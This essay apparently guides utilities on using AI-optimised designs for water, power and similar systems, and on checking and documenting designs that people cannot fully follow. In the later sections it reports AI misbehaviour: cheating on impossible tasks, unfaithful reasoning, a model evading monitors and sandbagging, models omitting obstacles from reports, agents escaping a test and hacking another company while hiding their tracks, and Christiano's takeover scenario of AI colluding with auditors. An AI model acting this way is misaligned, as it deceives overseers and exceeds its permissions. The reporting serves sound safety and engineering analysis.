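The raw designs were too complicated to build or explain, so the team simplified the most promising ones. They set each mirror to let through as much or as little light as possible, and kept each change that barely reduced sensitivity. They tested removing the spaces between components in the same way. This automated stage usually eliminated most of the lasers. The physicists then replaced groups of components with simpler equivalents, such as one mirror for a pair that only shifted the light's phase, and ran the optimiser again on the result.

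After that, Krenn and colleagues could recognise parts of the designs. Most of the designs they examined send light into the detector's two arms from the far sides, whereas existing detectors split one beam at the corner. They worked out that the unusual arrangement responds to gravitational waves just as the standard one does. It can also run on weaker lasers and has one fewer thing to control.

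The simplified, readable designs also revealed a fault in the main search, which had left out thermal noise from the mirror coatings. The team found this noise unacceptably high in designs with very short cavities between mirrors. Because they knew which cavities caused it, they could raise the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimise again.

The paper explains three designs in detail. One of them, meant for observing what happens after two neutron stars merge, remained the least intuitive, and the team gave up half the sensitivity for a simpler layout. The number of events a detector can observe grows roughly with the cube of its sensitivity, so halving the sensitivity would cut observations to about an eighth. The paper estimates that the best design for this purpose would detect 69 times as many events as the optimised Voyager. An eighth of that is about nine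 times as many, which is still a large improvement, but a very large loss for the sake of legibility.

The explanations came from specialists, two of them at the laboratory that runs the existing detectors. They had a well-tested theory of optics and a reliable simulator, and could compare the strange parts with devices already described in the literature. Few water companies have staff with equivalent skills and months to spare. An owner who plans to have a design explained after buying it should name the people who will explain it and include the cost of their time in the price.

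### How to get a legible design

Legibility is easier to ask for before the search starts. The most direct way to get it is to restrict the search to forms that people can read, as Google did when it searched among programs instead of neural networks. A water company could require pumps to follow rules based on tank level and time of day, and let the optimiser choose only the levels and times. Operators would already understand such rules. But the search would miss any good schedule that needs other information, such as tomorrow's forecast, so somebody has to choose the permitted forms carefully.

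A looser method adds a penalty for complexity to the cost f(x), so the optimiser minimises f(x) + λC(x). C(x) measures complexity and might count the valves, the different pipe sizes or the rules in a control program. λ is the amount the owner will pay to remove one unit of complexity. Few owners can say in advance what λ should be, but they can run the search with several values and compare the cheapest designs for each level of complexity.

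*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) applies a similar procedure to programs that AlphaEvolve wrote to predict how people and language models play a repeated game. The researchers plotted each program's accuracy against its Halstead effort, a score that rises with the number and variety of operations and variables in the code. They then studied the simplest programs that predicted well rather than the most accurate ones. They caution that the programs are hypotheses about how the players decide, since a readable program can fit the data for the wrong reasons.

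No complexity score can replace a human reader's judgment of a design. Thompson's circuit has few components, yet it remains baffling. Kohli said in the interview that simplicity has no crisp definition and depends on the human observer. The owner's own operators should therefore compare the shortlisted designs, because a design that is simple to a control engineer may be unreadable to them.

A third method extracts rules from a learned controller. Suppose a neural network decides each hour whether to run a pump, based on the tank level, the electricity price and the expected demand. Engineers simulate many situations and record what the network does in each. They then fit a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the tank below 2.5 metres?", that matches the network's decisions as often as possible. The tree's choices may lead to tank levels the network never reached,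 so the engineers also record what the network would do at those levels and fit the tree again.

The owner can use the tree to explain the network or to replace it. If the network keeps running the pump, operators who rely on the tree will be wrong about what the pump will do whenever the two disagree. A tree that matches the network in 97 per cent of hours is wrong for about 263 hours a year, and those may well be the unusual hours when operators most need to know what the pump will do. If the tree runs the pump, the explanation is exact. Performance may drop, but engineers can measure the drop by testing the tree.

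Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, reach a similar conclusion from two Austrian projects on AI control of heating, ventilation and lighting. They regard explanations added afterwards as approximations and recommend simpler control policies from the start where possible. They say their advice comes from project experience and still needs formal testing.

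The last method is to build from standard modules. A designer can divide a town's network into twenty zones, each with the same arrangement of inlet valve, pressure control and meter, and let the optimiser choose sizes and connections. Operators who learn one zone then know most of what they need about the other nineteen. The drawback is that some equipment will be larger than necessary, such as the standard inlet in the smallest zone. Modules help only if they affect one another through a few known connections. If closing the inlet of one zone changes the pressure in six others, operators still have to think about the whole network.

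### Readable lines in an unreadable program

Google wanted a form that people could read, and its scheduling rule is readable because it is seven lines long and does one thing. A language model can now write control programs in the languages engineers already use, with a comment on every line, but a program of several thousand lines can be hard to understand as a whole even if each line is clear.

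In an example from the AlphaEvolve white paper, the system made 15 rounds of changes to a program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. According to comments in the code, one addition injects noise to encourage exploration, another penalises large values to keep the calculation stable, and another varies a limit in cycles. A programmer can follow each of these but has to run the program to find out what they do together. That hardly matters here, because mathematicians can check the resulting multiplication method exactly without understanding how the program found it.

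A controller's effects depend on the plant as well as the code. Zech and colleagues note that even a complete reading of a building's control code won't show how the building will behave, since the behaviour comes from the two interacting. A small invented example shows how this can go wrong with only three rules for a water tank:

- Start the pump when the tank falls below 3 metres.
- Keep the pump off while electricity is expensive, unless the tank falls below 2.5 metres.
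- Open the emergency link to the neighbouring zone when the tank falls below 2.6 metres.

Each rule is sensible on its own, so an operator who looks for a faulty line won't find one. The problem is how the rules interact. On an evening when the price is high, the pump stays off and the tank falls to 2.6 metres. The link then opens, and water from the neighbouring zone holds the level there. Because the tank never reaches 2.5 metres, the pump never starts, and the neighbouring zone supplies both areas until the price drops.

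Three rules form three pairs to check for conflicts, but 200 rules form 19,900. A person who writes 200 rules by hand spends weeks with them and learns some of the conflicts, whereas a language model can produce that many before anyone has read the first. Owners can limit the length of the program and require that all the conditions affecting a pump or valve appear in one place. With the pump rules and the link rule side by side, a reader would be more likely to notice that 2.6 is higher than 2.5.

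Later changes should be small too. If an engineer asks the model to fix the tank rules and it returns a new version of the whole program, what operators learned about the old version may no longer apply. Asking for the smallest change that fixes the problem leaves operators only a few lines to read.

### What legibility is worth

Suppose an owner is choosing between two designs for a town's pumping system. The figures are invented. The legible design costs €20 million over 20 years, and the opaque one costs €400,000 (2 per cent) less. Either system has two faults a year, each of which cuts off 2,000 customers. A crew restores supply in three hours with the legible design but needs five with the opaque one, because it has to call the supplier to find out what is wrong.

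If an hour without water costs each customer €5, the two extra hours cost €40,000 a year. Over 20 years, discounted at 4 per cent a year, that comes to about €540,000, which is more than the saving. The two designs cost the same overall if the opaque one adds about an hour and a half to each fault.

The table assumes a 1 per cent chance each year that the opaque system has a much worse failure, one that nobody can diagnose and that leaves 30,000 people without water for two days. It also shows what happens if the opaque design is 10 per cent cheaper.

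| Over 20 years, in euros | Opaque design 2% cheaper | Opaque design 10% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | 400,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Two extra hours per fault | −540,000 | −540,000 |
| Chance of a two-day outage | −980,000 | −980,000 |
| Result of choosing the opaque design | −1,120,000 | +480,000 |

The largest deduction depends on the 1 per cent figure, which is the least certain number because nobody has records to estimate it from. If the figure were 2 per cent, even the cheaper opaque design would not be worth its price.

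The comparison must also include how often each system fails. If the opaque design had one ordinary fault a year instead of two, its ordinary outages would cost €50,000 a year, compared with €60,000 for the legible design, despite the longer repairs. Not counting the two-day outage, the opaque design would then be the better choice even at 2 per cent.

Projected savings also assume that operators leave the system switched on. Zech and colleagues report from experience that building operators disable control systems they do not trust, often after a minor fault that caused discomfort, such as flickering lights or temperature swings. If operators switch off an optimiser for a third of the year, a projected 2 per cent saving on running costs falls to about 1.3 per cent.

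### When an opaque design is the better choice

Owners want legibility because it helps keep the water and power on. If an opaque design would do that better, or save enough money to pay for a second main, insisting on a legible one harms customers. The neutron-star detector shows how much a legible design can give up. A supposedly legible design may also be hard to follow when it covers a whole city's network. The case for accepting an opaque design is good when the gain is large, and strongest where nobody has to work on the system while it is running.

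Computer chips fit that description. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean reports that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. A technician who finds a faulty chip can replace it without needing to know how the circuit works. An operator at a burst main, by contrast, has to close valves inside the network and predict the result within minutes.

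It also helps if people can check each result regardless of how the AI produced it. An arithmetic circuit, for example, has one correct output for every input. According to the white paper, Google's chip designers confirmed that an earlier, simpler circuit change was correct, and standard design software independently found the same improvement. Parts of grid operation can be checked in a similar way. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve helped a neural network find feasible solutions to a power-flow problem in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent. A feasible solution obeys the physics and limits of the grid. Conventional software can test for this before anyone acts on a solution, so people can reject infeasible ones without understanding the network. Checking a complete design is much harder because it has to cover all the situations the design may meet over decades.

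The gain should also last once the system is in service, and the owner needs a tested fallback, either manual operation or simple automation. A pumping schedule that cuts the electricity bill for reasons no engineer can explain may meet all these conditions. Operators can check from the monthly bill whether it still works, and they can return to plain level switches the same evening if it causes problems. Unexplained pipe sizes are a much worse candidate, because the pipes stay in the ground for decades and operators can't simply switch back to wider ones.

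## Checking a design that people cannot follow unaided

Some designs are opaque because the owner decided the gain was worth the loss of clarity, and others are too large for anyone to understand as a whole. Either way, the owner needs evidence that the design will work. Engineers can get this evidence in several ways, each of which leaves something different unknown.

This example uses the protection scheme of an electrical substation, with invented figures. Two transformers supply a busbar, a metal bar from which lines called feeders run to the town's customers. When a tree brings down a feeder, the current rises to many times its normal level. A relay that measures the current has to open that feeder's breaker before the wires overheat. Relays at the transformers are the backup. They have to trip later than the feeder relay because disconnecting a transformer can cut off many more customers.

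A widely used type of relay trips after 0.14 × M / ((I/P)^0.02 − 1) seconds. I is the current, P is the pickup current, below which the relay never trips, and M is a multiplier. A larger M makes the relay slower. A feeder relay with P at 400 amperes and M at 0.1 trips in 0.23 seconds at 8,000 amperes and in 0.50 seconds at 1,600.

Anyone with a calculator can work out what one relay will do. But suppose an AI tool chose eight sets of settings for each of 40 relays in this substation and its neighbours. A program switches between the sets as lines open and solar output changes. The tool's objective was to clear faults as fast as possible, with the constraint that each backup relay trip at least 0.3 seconds after the feeder relay. If every relay can use any of its eight sets, there are about 10³⁶ combinations, and no engineer at the utility can predict what the whole scheme will do.

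### Five checks, from strongest to weakest

A formal proof is the strongest check because it covers every case in a mathematical model. Suppose one transformer is out for maintenance. A fault then draws at most 5,000 amperes, all of which flows through both the remaining transformer and the damaged feeder. The transformer relay has P at 1,000 and M at 0.134. Both relays trip faster as the current rises, but the transformer relay speeds up more, so the gap between them shrinks. At 5,000 amperes, the transformer relay trips at 0.57 seconds and the feeder relay at 0.27. The gap is therefore at least 0.30 seconds at every lower current, and engineers don't have to test each one. Software can extend this reasoning to all 40 relays if engineers can write the scheme in a form that it accepts.

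A proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. Below 1,000 amperes, the transformer relay never trips, so it satisfies "never trips too early" but gives the feeder no backup. To catch this, an engineer has to think of requiring the backup to trip within, say, two seconds. The proof would then fail, and the failure would show where the gap is.

Simulation can find a problem in seconds, but only in the cases someone has listed. If the tool had considered only faults with both transformers running, each transformer would have carried half of the 8,000 amperes, and an M of 0.106 would have been enough for the 0.3-second gap. With one transformer out, the same settings give a gap of 0.18 seconds. Breakers take time to open, so the backup might trip as well, and one fallen tree would cut power to the whole town.

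Engineers should also withhold some test scenarios from the design tool, in case it produces settings that pass the tests it knows about but few others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper about using AI agents for safety research, cites a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but a utility can easily write constraints that no protection scheme satisfies, and it needs to know when it has done so.

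Physical tests cover far fewer cases than simulation, but they don't depend on a model. Technicians pass a known current through a feeder, time the relay, let it open the real breaker, and then connect customers a few at a time. This catches errors in the installed equipment that aren't in the design. If someone installed a current sensor with twice the ratio that the settings assume, the relay measures half the real current and doesn't respond to anything below 800 amperes. However, nobody will short-circuit a working busbar at 8,000 amperes to test every combination of settings.

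Another team can design a second scheme from the same requirements without seeing the AI's. If the two schemes respond differently to a fault, one of them is wrong or the requirements are ambiguous. Even if they agree, both may miss a case that the requirements leave out. A plain textbook scheme costs less to design and can serve as the fallback. Comparing it with the AI's more complicated scheme also shows how much speed the AI's scheme gains.

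The weakest check is to ask an AI to explain or criticise the design. A criticism can still be very useful, because engineers can simulate the fault it describes and see whether it is real. An approval gives them nothing to simulate, so its value depends on how reliable the AI is.

### Whether passing the tests is enough

If the scheme passes all the tests, it is fair to ask why anyone should also understand it. Customers want electricity, and understanding the system is useful mainly for predicting how it will behave. Tests measure that behaviour directly, and they can give the right answer when an engineer's explanation is wrong. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023) that most people already depend on things they don't understand, such as an Amazon warehouse, and that it is "not inherently bad" if only AIs understand some of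 them.

A common objection to relying on tests alone is that they cover only the conditions people foresaw, and operators are needed for the rest. If engineers simulate 10,000 faults and the design handles every one, a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials) lets them be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 0.03 per cent of cases. But the rule applies only if the faults that occur in service come from the same mix as the simulated ones.

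Suppose a flood disables both transformers, and operators supply the busbar through a long line from the next town. Nobody put this arrangement on the list, so the 10,000 successes don't show whether the protection would work in it. A short circuit at the far end of a feeder would normally draw 1,600 amperes, but the weak supply can deliver only 450, so the feeder relay takes 5.9 seconds to trip instead of half a second. At 390 amperes it would never trip, and a fallen wire could stay live.

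An operator could prevent this without following all 40 relays. If she knew that relays of this type are slow when the supply is weak, she could ask for lower pickup currents before closing the breaker. Operators may not be able to understand the whole scheme, but a few principles like this one can cover many unforeseen cases.

OpenAI gives a similar warning about tests of its own technology. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report for that model, states in a September 9 update that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

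Defenders of testing can answer that the list of test cases should be longer, and that AI is good at adding to it. A language model might well suggest the flooded transformers. Engineers would then have to decide whether the arrangement is possible and how the relays should respond, which takes some understanding but less than inventing the case. Defenders of testing can also point out that operators make mistakes. An operator who misunderstands the scheme may do more harm than one who leaves it alone, so relying on operators' understanding works only if the utility trains its staff and gives them time to think.

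Both sides are right about different parts of the same substation. The software that cleans up the current signal inside each relay can stay unexplained, like the circuit in Google's chips, because technicians can test it thousands of times and swap a faulty relay for a spare. But operators need to understand the order in which the relays trip, because they change the layout of the network in an emergency and have to know which relay now backs up which. Good test results are also weaker evidence when the dangerous event is so rare that the utility can't learn from repeated failures.

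### Whether an AI's explanation is true

An AI might give operators the understanding they lack by explaining its own design. Suppose the tool reports that it set M to 0.134 to preserve the 0.3-second gap. That may be the reason, or the tool may have copied the number from an old settings file and added the reason afterwards. Researchers have studied this problem in language models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An explanation is "faithful" if it mentions what really influenced the answer.

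In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether AI models' stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it acknowledges what influenced the answer. Twelve openly available models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. One kind of hint presented an answer as the user's suggestion, and another put it in the question's metadata. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7 per cent of these cases, for Seed-1.6-Flash, and 89.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did, so a utility can't assume that a larger model's explanations are more faithful.

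Young extended a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Young also describes a logic-puzzle study by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but less than 2 per cent of helpful ones. An old settings file is much more like a helpful hint, so a model may not acknowledge its influence.

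These rates are rough. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The questions came from exams, so a utility can't use the rates to predict how often an explanation of relay settings will be unfaithful. But in the experiments, some models commonly gave clear and plausible explanations that left out the real influence on their answers.

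A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working, but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Operators will normally see the final answer or a summary of it, so a utility that wants the better evidence has to ask the supplier for the working and keep it.

Some of a model's written reasoning deserves more trust than average. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research finding that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to reach its answer. At other times the reasoning is "performative", and the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. The working behind a long calculation is therefore better evidence of how the model reached its answer than the reasons it gives for a quick judgement.

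Engineers can avoid part of the problem by asking for the explanation as a calculation they run themselves. If the calculation shows that 0.134 preserves the gap, the reason is valid wherever the number came from. Running the calculation won't reveal omissions, though. The tool may have detected the weak supply from the next town, found no settings that worked, and dropped the case. Every reason it gives for the remaining settings could then be correct, and the operators would still be unprepared for the flood.

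The newest models may make such omissions harder to find. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra's "monitorability has decreased" compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour, here mostly by reading the model's chain of thought. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks.

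OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage of the system card reporting that monitorability also fell on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. A utility could therefore have a tool that misbehaves less often but is harder to catch when it does.

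Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed by GPT-6 Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly. They mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further and build models whose reasoning people can't read at all. OpenAI also found that the newer GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, according to findings the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This matters more immediately for design work, because a protection engineer might not learn of the one relay for which the tool never found a safe setting.

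### Why several AI checkers can share one mistake

Asking ten AIs to review a design instead of one gives a utility less protection if they all rely on the same data. Suppose each reviewer has a one in ten chance of missing a certain flaw. If they make mistakes independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if they all read the network's layout from the same file, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the file is out of date in a way that hides the flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 2 per cent. Adding more reviewers who use that file can't reduce the chance below 2 per cent.

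*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the same problem in research on AI safety. In its example, an AI agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming against its developers. Ten independent results would be reassuring, but if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, the danger is much greater than the evidence suggests.

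The paper gives three sources of such shared errors. AI agents may have the same training data, architecture or internal weights, and the same biases from training. The people who review their work share blind spots. The research process can build the same assumptions and methods into every study. At the substation, these sources would be AI reviewers with similar training, engineers who learned from the same textbook, and the single network file. The paper also warns that the links can change suddenly. For example, a flood that disables both transformers would invalidate every review that assumed a strong supply at the same time.

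Researchers have measured how much AI checkers' errors overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) did a similar analysis with another panel. Both convert the overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail on the same items.

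| Panel | Judges | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Nine-judge panel | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* |

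The three leading models come from three companies, but together they provide little more evidence than one. As the number of models n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them, so at a correlation of 0.56 even a thousand such models would provide less evidence than two independent judges. Hossain and colleagues warn that the figure measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

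Majority voting was disappointing too. On one set of questions, the three models averaged 92 per cent accuracy. Their majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time, but would have been right about 98 per cent of the time if their errors had been independent. On a second set, about safety, the majority was right 68 per cent of the time, while the models averaged 71. In the nine-judge study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. In about half of those 51, the judges saw a contradiction that wasn't there.

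Using better models does not stop an AI reviewer from sharing the errors of the AI that produced the design. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more errors, even across companies and architectures. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models also scored less accurate models too highly, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. An AI reviewer could likewise approve a faulty relay setting because it would have chosen that setting itself.

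All of these experiments used general questions, so the correlations for engineering reviews may be higher or lower. A utility can find out by planting fifty known errors in old protection schemes and counting how many are missed by all of its AI reviewers. This follows the advice of Hossain and colleagues to look for shared mistakes using a small set of trusted examples. They also found that leading models shared few errors with small ones, so mixing the two makes a panel somewhat more independent, though not always more accurate. On the first set of questions, the mixed panel in the table was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the three leading models.

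Adding a different kind of evidence helps more. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes sending a panel's riskiest approvals to "grounded verification", which checks them against outside evidence instead of relying on the judges' opinions. In the substation, this could mean a simulation or a current test. A conversation with the operator who remembers the last flood may be just as useful. These can also be wrong, but they are unlikely to fail for the same reason as three language models.

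Another proposal is to have two AIs debate the design while a person judges the disputed point. Debate suits a claim that depends on a chain of steps, such as the proof of the 0.3-second gap, because one broken step is enough to refute it. The claim that the scheme is safe is harder to judge because it combines many uncertain findings that may rest on the same assumptions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* concludes that existing debate methods can't combine such findings properly and people would still have to make some difficult judgements.

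The paper expresses more concern about AI safety research than about most fields, because one undetected error there could be catastrophic before anyone can correct it. A utility is in a better position with ordinary faults, because trees fall on feeders every winter and each fault shows whether the relays tripped in the right order. Floods that disable both transformers are too rare to expose errors this way.

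### When people can judge only by results

In 2021 Christiano wrote a story about a society that goes much further in this direction. At first, AI systems help design and run factories, warehouses and power plants, and people can follow what is happening. Then the designs become too complicated for people to tell why one is better than another, or how each one trades robustness against cost, so they judge factories by their products and investments by their returns.

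Some of the results turn out to be false. One factory colludes with the automated auditors that value its output, and reports excellent earnings that don't exist. People respond sensibly by penalising the systems when they discover fraud, adding sensors and auditing the auditors. This works for a long time, and most people become richer and healthier. But AI also designs the sensors and the audits, and eventually people can find out what a factory makes only by asking another AI. Watchdog systems still give warnings, but nobody can tell which ones are real.

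Eventually machines take over or destroy the sensors that people use to detect problems. By then people have lost control or are dead, but the records still show that all is well.

Christiano introduced this as a story in which, compared with what he expects, AI is somewhat harder to align with human intentions, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse. He placed it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. In the discussion that followed, he said the main difference from his own forecast was time. He expects people to have much longer to work on the problem than the characters do, and to make much more progress.

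His 2023 talk gives further reasons for hope. He put the chance of outcomes like this at "tens of percent" and did not consider them very likely. No solution he knew of seemed great, but many might work. If the danger is real, he expected laboratories to produce fairly compelling demonstrations of it in advance. He also said that AI systems will keep other AI systems in check even in good futures, so relying on automated checks is not in itself a failure.

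Events in 2026 support Christiano's expectation of early warnings. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, hacked into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks, according to *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026). People found out, and OpenAI later paused some of its model development. But Christiano also warned that a system trained on its detected failures may learn either not to misbehave or to avoid only the kinds of misbehaviour that people detect. He didn't know which was more likely.

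A utility is far from the end of this story, but it could start judging designs only by their results without noticing. Suppose the tool that set the 40 relays also configures the fault recorders and writes the monthly summary of what they recorded. If relays trip in the wrong order, the engineers will learn of it only through the system that chose the settings. A recorder that technicians install separately and read themselves would give the engineers another way to find out.

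## Documenting the design and handing it over

Suppliers and designers usually know things about a system that its operators don't. Operators may discover the gap only when something fails, as happened in South Australia on 28 September 2016.

### A limit that the grid operator did not know about

Just before the failure, South Australia was using 1,826 megawatts of electricity, according to *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report by the Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the grid there. Wind farms supplied 883 megawatts, gas plants 330, and lines from neighbouring Victoria 613.

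Soon after 4.16 pm, tornadoes damaged three transmission lines. The resulting short circuits made the voltage dip six times in about a minute and a half. Wind turbines can ride through such a dip by briefly suspending their normal control and staying connected, and they did so each time. But the control software at eight wind farms also counted the dips. When the count exceeded a preset limit, the turbines disconnected, stopped or reduced their output. A ninth farm, Mt Millar, lost power because its turbines drop to zero output during a dip and recover slowly.

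| Wind farms | Dips tolerated in two minutes | Power lost (MW) | Limit after the blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallett, Hallett Hill, The Bluff, North Brown Hill, Clements Gap | 2 | 198 | 6 at some, 15–19 at others |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North, Snowtown South | 5 | 194 | 20 |
| Mt Millar | No fixed number | 65 | No new limit |
| Waterloo | 10 | No lasting loss | Unchanged |

The nine farms lost about 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds, only about 35 of them because of high winds. More power flowed in from Victoria to fill the gap, until a protection scheme disconnected the overloaded main link. That removed about another 900 megawatts, roughly half of what the state was using. An automatic scheme should then have cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest, but the grid's frequency fell too fast for it to work. At 4.18 pm all 850,000 customers lost power. Most had it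 back by midnight, and the last on 11 October.

AEMO had not known that the turbines counted dips. Before a wind farm connects to the grid, its owner gives AEMO a computer model of it, and none of the affected farms' models included the counter. AEMO's simulations therefore could not have shown the turbines disconnecting for this reason. No one had reported the behaviour after earlier faults either.

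The limit existed because repeated dips strain a turbine's moving parts and heat its resistors. When AEMO asked, the owners said they could raise the limit to some extent without harming the turbines, and they soon did. On 3 March 2017 three faults occurred on the grid within two seconds, and the first group of farms in the table stayed connected. AEMO thinks that under the old settings some or all of their turbines would probably have disconnected. Its modelling indicates that South Australia would have remained connected to Victoria in 2016 if the wind farms had kept running.

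The Australian Energy Regulator's *Black System Event Compliance Report* found that AEMO had failed to take all reasonable steps before the blackout to keep itself informed of abnormal conditions. But a general duty to stay informed is weak protection against a hidden counter, since an operator has no reason to ask about something it doesn't suspect. Even when AEMO asked owners about their limits after the blackout, two had not replied by the time of the final report and a third said it couldn't provide the information.

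### A control function missing from the pilots' manual

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight. The crew countered it until they lost control, and 189 people died. A second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

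Boeing defended the omission by arguing that pilots already had a procedure for unwanted movement of the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controlled, whatever the cause. The argument has some merit, because another crew had the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely without knowing that MCAS existed. But the next crew did not find that solution in time.

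The US regulator had accepted the omission because it believed MCAS worked only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely make. By then Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about this change.

AI designed neither the turbines nor MCAS, and in both cases people at the supplier knew about the function. But the cases show that a function can go unnoticed in normal operation and still determine what happens in an emergency, and that tests based on a supplier's description can't reveal what the description leaves out. Operators of an AI-designed controller could be worse off, since the supplier might not have noticed the function either.

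### A design authority inside the operating company

The nuclear industry has worked on this problem for decades because its plants last so long. A plant that runs for 40 years or more will probably outlast the careers of its own staff and the designers' staff, as the World Nuclear Association's *Implementation of the Design Authority Within a Nuclear Operating Organization* (2017) points out.

When a new nuclear plant starts up, its designers hand over safety documents, manuals and drawings. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency warns in *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (INSAG-19, 2003) that this transfer is never complete. Much of the specialised knowledge stays with the designers, whose companies may later change hands or disappear.

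INSAG-19 therefore recommends that each operating company have a design authority, a body that keeps the knowledge of the design and formally approves every change to it. The design authority can assign responsibility for parts of the plant, such as the steam generators, to outside companies called responsible designers. It must keep overall responsibility itself, so it has to know enough about every part to understand the outside companies' work and its effect on the rest of the plant.

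In aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer normally keeps this role. Airlines flying the 737 MAX relied on Boeing to understand the design and to tell them what mattered.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets out what it expects of a design authority in *Design Authority Capability* (2025). The design authority should be independent of the people who run the plant and report to the company's board. It should be able to reject a design change and to recommend that the plant stop operating. When it buys design work, it has to be an "intelligent customer", one that understands what it is buying. The guide's list of required knowledge begins with "a detailed understanding of why the design is as it is" and includes the ability to reproduce the design calculations if necessary.

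An AI supplier could be a responsible designer under these rules, but it would have to stop some common software practices. ONR says outside designers must not bypass the design authority by dealing directly with plant operators. A supplier bypasses the design authority when it sends new settings over the internet straight to a utility's relays. The design authority also needs the written record of the agreed problem to reproduce a calculation after the supplier withdraws the AI model.

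Small organisations will struggle to do all this. Nuclear Engineering International notes that even in the nuclear industry, new and small operators may find it hard to maintain a design authority, especially if they bought a finished plant from a single supplier. A town's water company with only five or six engineers could appoint one of them as its design authority, with a deputy, or share a design authority with neighbouring companies. ONR adjusts its scrutiny to the size of the hazard, and a pumping station doesn't need the same organisation as a reactor.

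### Keeping the requirements, documents and plant in agreement

A design authority needs a routine for noticing when the system no longer matches its description. This routine is called configuration management, and it keeps the system's requirements, its documentation and the physical system consistent with one another. In South Australia, the turbines had a counter that was missing from the models, so the documentation did not match the plant.

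A small repair can cause the same problem. Suppose pipe 6 in the two-loop network bursts, and the crew replaces 100 metres of the 10-inch pipe with 8-inch pipe because that is what the depot has. The repair looks finished once the water comes back on, but the narrower stretch adds almost a metre of friction loss at normal flow. Junction 7 had less than 0.7 metres of pressure to spare, so it is now below the required 30 metres, while the drawing still shows a compliant network.

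Nobody can expect the crew to know how little margin the optimiser left. Under configuration management, the crew reports the substitution, and the design authority either accepts the lower pressure in writing or orders the right pipe. The same applies to operating changes. ONR expects plant operators to tell the design authority about any that might affect safety, even if the equipment stays the same.

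### What the record should contain

The record starts with the design inputs, as engineers and operators agreed them before the run. It names the tool and its version, including the model and the supplier's instructions if a language model was involved. It also lists the installed settings, the range within which staff may change them, and the binding constraints.

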